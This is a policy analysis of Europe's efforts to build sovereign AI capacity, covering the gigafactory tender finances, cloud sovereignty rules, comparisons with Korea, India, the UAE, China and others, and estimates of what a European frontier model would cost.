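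EuroHPC's most powerful supercomputer is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts it at about 24,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems in November. That ranking overstates how public machines compare with private ones, because it uses a scientific calculation as its test and many companies never enter their AI clusters. EuroHPC JU's July release counts France's Alice Recoque, which will not arrive until 2027, among the machines already deployed.

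A training run of $N$ operations on $n$ H100-equivalents takes roughly

$$t = \frac{N}{n \times 4\times10^{14}}$$

seconds, if each chip sustains about 40% of its peak speed. At the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, JUPITER would finish in 12 days. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take it 20 months with no other users. Hundreds of research groups share the machine, so nobody will get it for that long. The AI factories can train respectable mid-sized models and adapt open-weight ones, but they can't train a frontier model.

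### Gigafactories: the money

The European Commission announced AI gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, its plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. According to BeBeez, it wanted three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, for €20 billion in total. By June, 76 groups had submitted low-cost, non-binding expressions of interest in building them on 60 sites in 16 member states. The Commission called the response overwhelming.

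Regulation 2026/150, adopted in January 2026, let public bodies support a site by paying part of the cost of its computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time once it opened. The call for tenders of 30 July 2026 offers only the promise to buy.

Taxpayers pay nothing for a site that never opens, because payments start only when a site passes a technical audit. They then continue for five years. But the builders must raise all the money themselves, and EuroHPC JU estimates the cost at €4–5 billion or more per site.

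The call covers up to seven sites of two sizes:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases, committed | €100m | €200m |
| EU purchases, if the next budget allows | up to €400m | up to €800m |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at opening | 19 months | 12 months |
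| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at full size | 6 months | 5 months |

The committed purchases total €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 onwards, which governments have yet to agree. Member states must at least match EU spending, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). About €2 billion of the €30 billion headline figure is therefore firm public money.

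Even the EU's €5 billion is a maximum. Its purchases of computing time from a site may not exceed 17% of what the site spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. If it spent €4 billion, the EU would buy at most €680 million of computing time.

### What a gigafactory could train

The promise of 100,000 chips has also shrunk. In 2025 it could be read as 100,000 of the newest chips, but the tender is written in terms of H100-equivalents. One of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so about 40,000 of them would meet the requirement for a large site. OpenAI's Abilene site, which runs on those chips, already had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, while all seven gigafactories together need only 220,000 when they open.

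A full-size large site could still do the training run in the table in five months. It would be a frontier machine by 2025 standards, though frontier runs will probably be much bigger by the time it is built.

EU and national purchases together can reach 34% of a site's equipment cost. If a site has to earn twice its equipment cost over five years to cover the building, electricity, interest and a profit as well, public bodies would be buying about 17% of its time, equivalent to ten months of the whole machine. At a large site, 60% of the public time goes to development work, which gives six months, just enough for one such run. A European developer would also need most of the site at once. Operators must make their "best efforts" to clear the machine for very large jobs, but they don't have to break contracts with other customers.

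The timetable is also a problem. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they have up to 18 months to open, so the first sites should start work in the second half of 2028. Expanding to full size could take another year after the next budget provides the money.

### Where the bids stand

Bidders for the AI gigafactories originally had until 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers three weeks before the original deadline is not very alarming, since companies tend to file large bids at the last moment, but none of the 76 expressions of interest had yet led to a bid.

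On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium gigafactory sites until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The deadline for the large sites passed on 3 December.

Several groups have made their plans public:

- Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. They have not yet chosen the Swedish site.
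- Portugal is backing a bid in the port of Sines with up to €200 million of national money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
- A group of French companies is behind a bid called AION.
- The German construction company Hochtief has lost two partners, Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos, as Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, reported on 4 December, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt. They were probably among the partners best placed to bring in customers.

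Deutsche Telekom has not decided whether to invest. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, called the tender disappointing in November, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. He had expected public bodies to fill 30 to 35% of a site and now expects 10 to 15% at most, close to the 17% in the rough calculation above. He also complained that operators must keep 60% of capacity free for the public sector, and said his investors could not finance this. The source of that figure is unclear. In the tender, 60% is the share of public purchases at a large site that goes to development work.

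Telekom's AI data centre in Munich, which opened in February, has sold out. The company is doubling the number of chips and raising the site's power to 20 megawatts. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs its IT services arm, said that money, land and electricity were available, but that everyone who offers them asks whether he can find enough customers. Telekom has an interest in asking for larger public purchases, but its experience still supports the view that Europe lacks computing power partly because too few customers will commit for years. A promise to buy a tenth of a site's capacity doesn't solve that problem.

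### Who would use them?

American companies may fill the gigafactories if European customers can't. The tender allows hyperscalers to become "anchor customers", whose long contracts reassure lenders, and the rules on European control do not fully apply to the services hyperscalers sell from the site. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, objects that Europe probably wants to depend less on the very companies that could make the sites profitable. It also questions the size of the sites, since the EU is betting that European researchers and companies will need this kind of computing at all.

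The first objection is strong, but the tender contains some safeguards. An EU-controlled company must lead each project. Data about the site's operations must stay in the EU, and public authorities can block users who threaten European security, including customers of a hyperscaler. Bidders must also plan to attract more European users over time and to run the site on European-controlled software within four years of opening. In a March letter written with another AI organisation, the German AI association KI Bundesverband had asked EuroHPC JU to go further and reject any group in which a large non-European cloud provider held a dominant position.

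None of these rules applies to the chips, and the tender only encourages bidders to consider European hardware later on. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería, but the letters wouldn't prevent the American government from restricting exports. A gigafactory would therefore give Europe more control over the building, the data and user access than over the equipment inside.

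### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The gigafactories would supply only a small part of the data-centre space the Commission wants. Its target, first set in April 2025, is to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to help by making data centres easier to build. Tripling looks slow compared with global sales of AI chips, whose combined computing power doubles about every nine months. But the target covers all data centres, and AI would probably take most of the new space.

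The other part of the Act sets four levels of assurance for cloud services and concerns what public bodies may buy. The Commission has already tried something similar in its own purchasing. In spring 2026 it chose four suppliers for a contract worth up to €180 million. It judged that no one outside the EU could block the services of three of them, but gave a lower grade to the fourth, which relied on S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud. European cloud associations called its inclusion "sovereignty washing".

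The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, warned against going further. ICLE's *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, written shortly before the Commission presented the Act, makes three main points about the market:

1. Few European clouds are good enough for frontier work. In SemiAnalysis's April 2026 ranking of companies that rent out AI clusters, only three EU-based firms reached the top three tiers: Nebius, Scaleway and GCORE. Only one of the Commission's four chosen suppliers did.
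2. Europe can't quickly build alternatives, because advanced chips and memory will remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.
3. AI laboratories and hyperscalers have already booked much of the best capacity for years ahead.

ICLE concludes that excluding foreign providers would mostly hurt Europeans. A developer such as Mistral would have to train on worse machines or outside Europe, and a company shut out of Claude, GPT or Gemini would lose the most productive tools while its foreign competitors kept them. ICLE also doubts that European ownership gives legal immunity, citing a case in which a Canadian authority demanded data that the French company OVH held in Europe. Instead of exclusion, it favours faster permits, more electricity and pooled European demand.

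On the opposing side are France and the heads of 25 European cloud companies, which would gain business from excluding foreign suppliers. They argue that a server in Frankfurt offers little protection if a foreign government can give orders to its owner. They want part of public purchasing reserved for European providers and a ban on suppliers that foreign law can reach. The OVH case weakens the promise of complete immunity from foreign law, but a demand for one customer's data is much less dangerous than an order to stop serving a whole continent.

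The strongest reply to ICLE is that the proposed Act's four levels apply to cloud services for the public sector, so Mistral could still rent American chips and a carmaker could still use Claude. The lowest level is open to American-owned providers, and the third allows exceptions for approved countries. ICLE's objection would apply in full only if governments extended the rules to private buyers or demanded the top levels for ordinary public work.

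ICLE's own figures also suggest that the quality of European clusters is a smaller obstacle than the number of available chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that training a model on a second-rank cluster such as Scaleway's costs about 15% more than on a good specialist one, even at the same hourly price for chips. Hyperscalers also cost about 10% more than a good specialist, so moving from one of them to Scaleway would raise the bill by roughly 5%. A European developer could accept that increase, but would find it much harder to get tens of thousands of available chips at Scaleway.

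The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models, which came after ICLE wrote, showed that Washington could take frontier models away from Europeans without any action by Brussels. It didn't support the cloud companies' case either, because the order applied to the models regardless of who owned the data centre. Rules on cloud ownership can protect a ministry's data and keep its other services running, but they can't guarantee access to someone else's model.

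### The Frontier AI Initiative and the expert forum

The programme closest to a European frontier laboratory is the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission plan to run as a public-private non-profit. They promised to make it the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations, which campaigns for such projects. It would offer competitive salaries and computing time, look for more reliable kinds of AI as well as more capable ones, and pass successful projects to private investors.

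CFG expected the Initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In July, the Commission was still promising updates and had an expert forum advising on the plan, and its announcement gave no budget, director or site. CFG says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, each six-month delay nearly doubles the cost. The projections by Abecassis and colleagues imply a slower rise, about 2.4 times a year. To train a frontier model, the Initiative would need well over a billion euros and a machine that no public body in Europe yet owns. It could be useful with much less as a research institute for new methods.

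The forum brings together more than 100 people from companies, investment firms, universities, think tanks and governments. They first met in April 2026, and the European Commission published their findings in July. The experts named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the top priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer copyright and data protection rules for training data, and better ways to attract and keep talent. Since private investment drives frontier AI, they thought Europe should first make itself a better place to invest. Some also wanted the EU to back a few risky projects, including alternatives to today's methods.

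The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive, which means until between April 2027 and April 2028, counting from their meeting. The first gigafactories will probably open after that, so if the experts are right, Europe's main response to its most urgent problem will come too late. The Commission could act faster on permits and grid connections, but a new data centre would still take years.

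### OpenEuroLLM and the national models

OpenEuroLLM has the narrower aim of building open language models that work in all the EU's official languages. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres began the project in February 2025 with a budget of roughly €37 million. In 2025 it published small reference models in 38 languages, which researchers can use to compare training data. The larger models need a lot of time on EuroHPC JU's supercomputers, which the EU helped pay for, but in March 2026 the project reported trouble getting that time.

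More computing time would help OpenEuroLLM but wouldn't make it a frontier project, because its whole budget is about 4% of the projected cost of the largest training run of 2026. It is most likely to be useful by supporting languages that commercial developers neglect and by publishing its data and methods, which most commercial developers keep secret.

In 2022, an international group of researchers led by Hugging Face used Jean Zay, a French state-owned supercomputer near Paris, to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. It was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, but few companies built products on it. The French state has since relied more on Mistral for models, while it prepares sites for private data centres and pays part of the cost of the Alice Recoque supercomputer.

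Germany's counterpart is Soofi, a publicly funded project to build an open model for industry. It trains at Telekom's Munich site, which it shares with paying customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. In 2025 Telekom agreed to provide Soofi with a little over 1,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800. At the speed assumed earlier for a recent Nvidia chip, Soofi's chips would need almost four months to reach even the AI Act's threshold. That is enough computing power to train a competent model whose training Germans can inspect and repeat, but a German company that wants the strongest model available will still have to buy it abroad.

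## What have other countries' sovereign models achieved?

China is the only country outside the United States whose own developers have come within a few months of the frontier. South Korea is the next closest. In August 2026 a Korean start-up's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, but most Koreans who use an AI app use ChatGPT. Other governments have paid for respectable open models and some useful services in local languages, or have attracted data centres that mainly serve American companies.

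### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government started a contest to build a national foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams, lent them Nvidia chips and planned to drop the weakest after each evaluation. The teams led by Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, took one of the empty places, but the ministry dropped it in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain.

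Motif's model scored well above the other three teams' on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said that no model from outside the United States and China had scored higher. It still eliminated Motif because benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points, with 35 for experts' judgment and 25 for users'. The index accounted for 25 of those 40 points, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. If the ministry gave a quarter of a point for each point on the index, which fits the averages it published, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points. A team that came last with both experts and users could fall up to 7.4 points behind the leaders on those two parts.

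The ministry had a reason for this, since a model that companies find awkward to use won't do much for Korean industry. But it had announced the contest as an effort to match frontier models, and it scored the entries largely on other criteria.

Europeans should probably pay more attention to Motif than to the three survivors. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 in the autumn, before Artificial Analysis made its index harder. If Motif 3 lost 12 to 16 points in that change, as other open models did, it would now score between 31 and 35, still above Large 4's 26. Motif may also have trained its model on fewer chips. The ministry was lending about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, apparently to each team, while Mistral used 3,800 for Large 4. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, though some people had suspected the teams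 of tuning their models to the tests.

Each surviving team now gets about 40 billion won ($30 million) of computing for six months. By September the government had concluded that this was too little. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a second programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). The state would buy shares in the project instead of giving grants, so that taxpayers could share in any profit. Companies would have to match the state's money. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. That is roughly $290,000 a chip, so it must cover much more than the chips. The other 800 billion won would buy training data.

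Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, and the programme should start in March. South Korea's economy is about a tenth of the size of the EU's, yet the planned sum is roughly three times what the EU has firmly committed to its gigafactories. Even with matching private money, it would be less than 2% of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The ministry says it wants to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so Korea is aiming to be a fast follower rather than to reach the American frontier.

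The frontier programme may make the first one unnecessary. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says companies and public bodies would use the better model if the frontier programme succeeded, so he wonders whether the first programme is still needed. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that not every factory needs a giant model and that cost, speed and security also matter. *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) reports that the companies eliminated from the contest are still using what they built, in defence, shipbuilding and robotics.

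### Do local-language models find users?

Korean consumers have mostly ignored home-grown chatbots. ChatGPT's mobile app had 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, according to 최 (2026), in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*. Claude had about 2.1 million, while SK Telecom's assistant, A., had 1.07 million and had lost over 40% of its users in a year. SK Telecom's model was among the best in the contest at Korean, so skill in the language evidently wasn't enough. (The figures cover phone apps only and leave out the web.)

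Naver closed its chatbot Clova X in April, and Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, closed its standalone AI app in October. Both companies now put AI inside services that Koreans already use. Lee (2026), in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*, reports that Naver's conversational search passed 4 million users in about two months, and that ads in its AI summaries led to purchases more than three times as often as ordinary search ads. Adding AI to existing services looks like a better way to reach users than a standalone chatbot, but Europe has no European search engine or messaging app with comparable reach. This approach also doesn't guarantee that people use a Korean model, since 13 million people had signed up for a version of ChatGPT inside Kakao's app by June.

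The South Korean government is about to find out how many people will use a free public chatbot that runs on Korean models. It has set aside 250 billion won for the service, with about 2,000 rented chips, which officials say is enough for 10 million users a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

India has a stronger case for local-language models, because it has 22 official languages and many people who would rather speak to a computer than type. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme of about $1.2 billion that began in 2024, offers developers subsidised computing time. The main beneficiary is Sarvam, a start-up founded in 2023. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the state may take 1 to 2% of the company in return for the subsidy, a stake that would be worth $15–30 million at Sarvam's latest valuation.

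Sarvam has published models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and is working on one with over a trillion. It has about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that the company handles more than two million conversations a day, transcribes over 500,000 hours of speech a month, and provides voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. Most customers for these services are organisations that need speech recognition or document processing in Indian languages. Consumers behave much as they do in Korea. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May, and Indians spent about 622 million rupees on the Claude app between April and June. Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous financial year was 451 million rupees, or about $5 million.

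On 16 November, Sarvam opened a service that runs models on Indian servers for other companies. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. A day later, its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (*Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, Business Standard, 2026). Critics object that public money is subsidising chips that run Chinese models. Bordoloi answers that the income keeps Sarvam in business while it does the harder research. Mistral, which started selling access to a Chinese model in August, is in a similar position.

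### Money and chips in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the huge state funds, cheap energy and quick permits that Europe says it lacks. Its main early success was Falcon, a series of open models from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. In 2023 Falcon 40B topped a popular ranking of open models. The institute trained that model's successor, which has 180 billion parameters, in Amazon's cloud. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university announced a reasoning model that its researchers had built by adapting Alibaba's Qwen. If the Korean ministry is right, no Emirati model scored as high as Motif's in August 2026.

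Abu Dhabi has done better as a host and an investor. State-backed funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the state-backed company G42 is building a very large data-centre campus whose first big customer is OpenAI. In November 2025, the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The condition, as Song and colleagues explain, was accepting American export controls and limits on working with China. The Emirates therefore have more computing power than almost any country of their size, but the United States can veto how they use it. Their example shows that capital and electricity alone don't produce a leading developer, though the Emirati government may be content to own shares in foreign ones.

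### Smaller bets

Four other governments have spent less, or have spent it on something other than a national frontier model.

| Country | Public money | Chips | Result and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Plan for ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) over five years | Mostly rented with a subsidy; SoftBank owns over 10,000 | Mid-sized Japanese-language models; civil servants use one for translation |
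| Canada | C$240 million for Cohere | Rented from the American company CoreWeave, in Ontario | The Command models, which Cohere sells to businesses |
| Switzerland | About 20 million francs, plus time on a public supercomputer | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips | Apertus, a fully open model that the telecoms company Swisscom offers to customers |
| Britain | Up to £500 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips in a public machine in Bristol | No national model, by design |

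In 2024 Japan began paying part of the computing costs of a range of companies and universities, which produced many small models but no leading one. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government wanted to put most of its money into one new company, with SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks among those involved, to train a model with about a trillion parameters. Korea, which had also divided its chips among several teams, moved in the same direction nine months later. Both governments had decided that each team had too few chips.

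Canada had Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and it trained many of the people who went on to build American models. Its main developer, Cohere, sells to companies that want to keep their data private and does not try to lead the general rankings. Cohere has since combined with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had also given up trying to lead those rankings.

Apertus, which the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, is the closest thing to the open pipeline that Cyron and Jitsev want for Europe. The developers published the training data and the methods along with the weights. They also removed material from websites that had opted out, even where they had collected it before the opt-out. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion fragments of text in over 1,000 languages. Training takes about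 six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the total was roughly

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) \approx 6\times10^{24}$$

operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold and about 1% of the largest run of 2025. Apertus is useful to researchers and to organisations that must know what went into a model. On general ability it was about a year behind good open models when it came out.

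Britain's Sovereign AI Unit invests in parts of the supply chain, such as young companies and scientific datasets, with the aim of owning something that others need. One early project, OpenBind, collects data on how drugs attach to proteins. A national frontier model was never realistic for the unit, because its whole budget would pay for only a little over half of the largest training run projected for 2026. The unit's strategy takes years to work, and it did not help the British government in June 2026, when the government asked the White House for an exemption from the Anthropic ban.

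### How China caught up

The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the American frontier in December 2026, and it did not come from a government competition. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. Moonshot and Z.ai are investor-backed start-ups, and Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. The Chinese state helped mainly by supporting chipmakers, keeping electricity cheap and keeping foreign rivals out.

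Rivalry made the Chinese laboratories efficient. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, used 2,048 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and buying the chips, but the run was still remarkably cheap. DeepSeek published V3's design, and Moonshot used a very similar one for its Kimi K2 the following year. Chinese laboratories can therefore build on their competitors' best work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each have to discover most things for themselves.

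Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also helped. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of putting over 16 million questions to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, the answers would cost about $640,000 at Opus 5.5's current price, a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run. But distillation cannot replace the training run, and a developer that only copies answers will always release its model after the one it copies.

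### Which of these conditions does Europe share?

Europe has the population and income for a large home market, but it shares that market with American companies. ChatGPT and Claude are not officially available in China, so Chinese developers compete only with one another there. Europe could create the same conditions only by cutting its own companies off from the best models, which is the harm sovereign AI is supposed to prevent.

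Europe comes closer to matching China in engineers. It trains many, but China keeps a large number of its graduates, and DeepSeek hired mostly young people from Chinese universities. Negele and colleagues list the talent pool among the things Europe lacks compared with China, along with industrial scale and centralised decisions. Centralised decisions may matter less than they suggest, since the Chinese government had little to do with DeepSeek's success.

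European developers can also distil American models, but at greater legal risk than Chinese developers. American companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and they could sue Mistral far more easily than Moonshot. European developers can legally distil Chinese open models instead, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose licence expressly allows it. That could bring a European developer close to the Chinese ones, though probably still some way behind.

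European companies can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but Europe has hardly used this advantage. China has to make its own AI chips, which are worse than Nvidia's, yet it has about twice as much AI computing power as Europe, partly because of smuggled chips. Europe's shortage therefore has more to do with money, customers and slow construction than with a lack of European-made chips, at least as long as Washington keeps allowing the sales.

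The biggest difference between China and Europe is probably the number of serious competitors. China has Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, each able to fund a laboratory from existing profits, and a group of start-ups that compete with them. Europe has only Mistral, and if it chooses a poor method, no other European company is close enough to take over.

### What do these cases say about regulation?

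India relies mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines for AI, and the United Arab Emirates has no general AI law. Neither has a leading model. Along with the examples of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, this is evidence that light rules are not enough to produce one.

South Korea has had a broad AI law since January 2026. Like the EU's, it covers high-impact uses and requires labels on AI-generated content. South Korea's privacy law is also strict. The regulator can fine companies up to 3% of their turnover, and suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app in 2025. Motif still built a model that outscored every European model, which suggests that privacy or AI laws don't rule out a strong developer.

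But the Korean AI law is much gentler in practice. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A European start-up faces fines of up to €15 million. The Korean government is also lending its developers chips, so a Korean founder has less reason to see the state as an obstacle.

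## What would it take for Europe to build a frontier model?

Europe would probably have to spend tens of billions of euros a year for several years. It would also have to buy most of the chips from American companies, and the US government could block those sales. The most detailed public budget, by Leicht, is about $500 billion over four years. Abecassis and colleagues think that middle powers could reach the frontier for far less by pooling what they already have. In December 2026, seven European governments founded a joint laboratory with a little over €1 billion.

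### What the price of a training run leaves out

The cost usually quoted for a frontier model covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Abecassis and colleagues put the most expensive run of 2026 at $1.1 billion, which several European governments could afford. But developers use most of their research computing for other work. They test ideas on small models and then on larger ones to see which still work at scale. They also generate training data with existing models, repeat failed jobs, and train models they never release.

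Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three developers spent on each:

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 10% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141m | 23% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong, but the costs of the final runs are estimates with wide margins. If a final run costs $C$ and takes a share $f$ of research computing, the total is

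$$R = \frac{C}{f}$$

A $1.1 billion training run therefore implies $5 billion to $11 billion of research computing. A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for others. But the evidence that catching up is cheaper remains weak. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share would drop to about 12% without its video model.

A developer must also pay for salaries, data and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

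Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, a cost that a new European laboratory could mostly avoid at first. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on training, according to press figures collected by Epoch AI. If about two-fifths of its current computing bill also goes on research, that is $16 billion a year. Anthropic's customers pay for it, but Mistral's revenue is less than 2% of Anthropic's, so a European project would need funding from elsewhere for nearly the whole bill.

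AI agents have also become a large research expense. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a European laboratory without a comparable model would have to buy from a competitor.

### Leicht's $500 billion, item by item

Leicht published his budget in June 2026, just after the American government shut down Fable 5. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and his numbers could be far off, but he is fairly confident in their order of magnitude.

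| Item | Cost over four years | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million chips and 5–6 gigawatts of data centres | $275–300bn | Market prices plus a large premium |
| Political compensation | $80bn | A guess |
| Staff | $65bn | Reported pay at Meta for the top researchers, otherwise a guess |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25bn | Valuations in mid-2026 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25bn | Recent rental prices |
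| Energy and grids | $13bn | A guess, and probably too low |
| Foreign AI agents | $3bn | A guess |
| **Total** | **$486–511bn** | |

The sum is right, but the budget leaves out data. Abecassis and colleagues say that the most expensive data are the answers and corrections developers buy from human experts. South Korea plans to spend about $600 million on data for its much smaller programme. The $500 billion also excludes the subsidies Leicht expects governments to provide for the model after its release.

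**Chips.** Leicht's figures of 3 million chips and 5.5 gigawatts are roughly consistent. OpenAI's site in Abilene ran about 100,000 chips of this generation on a little over 200 megawatts, so 3 million would need about 6 gigawatts. His price looks high. Epoch AI estimates that a large American site costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $165 billion for 5.5 gigawatts, and Leicht's figure is about 75% higher. He deliberately adds a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would be buying in a very tight market. At American prices, his whole budget would fall to around $375 billion.

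Three million chips is 30 times the 100,000 that the Commission first promised for each gigafactory. Measured in H100-equivalents, the unit used in the tender, Leicht's project would have as much computing power as 75 large gigafactories at full size, or more than twelve times the planned programme.

Even Leicht's project, which would reach 5 or 6 gigawatts around 2030, may be too small. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Leicht replies that the project would have far fewer customers to serve, so it could use most of its chips for research. This answer works well for the first model but less well later, because the project would need to gain customers to stop depending on subsidies.

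Leicht sets aside $3 billion for electricity and $10 billion for grids and power plants. At the American electricity price and 71% utilisation that Epoch AI uses in its data centre model, 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $2.9 billion a year. Negele and colleagues found that industrial electricity prices in the EU were 158% above American ones in 2023, which would raise the bill to over $7 billion a year. The site would grow gradually, so early bills would be lower, but $3 billion is hardly enough for four years. The shortfall would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

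**Staff.** Leicht divides the staff into three groups:

- about seven founders, who would share $2.5 billion,
- 150 senior researchers, for $10 billion, and
- 3,000 other staff, for $40 billion.

Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they give up when they leave an American company. This brings the total to $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion. His figure for senior researchers doesn't match his assumptions, since 150 people on $5–8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The 3,000 other staff would average $3.3 million a year each, which is extraordinary by European standards. He budgets this much because American companies pay largely in shares that may rise a great deal, while a government project would have to offer cash. The project could probably save tens of billions by hiring people who already live in Europe and would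 accept less.

The rest of the budget includes $25 billion for rented compute, which would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays xAI for one cluster. Another $25 billion was meant to buy about half the AI companies in the participating countries, but buying Mistral alone at its September valuation of €21 billion would use up most of it. The last $3 billion covers 18 months of foreign AI agents. If everyone on the project used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the bill would be about $2.8 billion, so this guess is reasonable at today's usage.

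The $80 billion for political compensation is the hardest figure to check. Leicht would use it to keep household electricity bills down, make power cheaper for industry, and pay both regions that host data centres and people who lose out to AI. He calls it "a package of bribes" and thinks the project would otherwise lose public support before it produced a model.

### A plan and a warning

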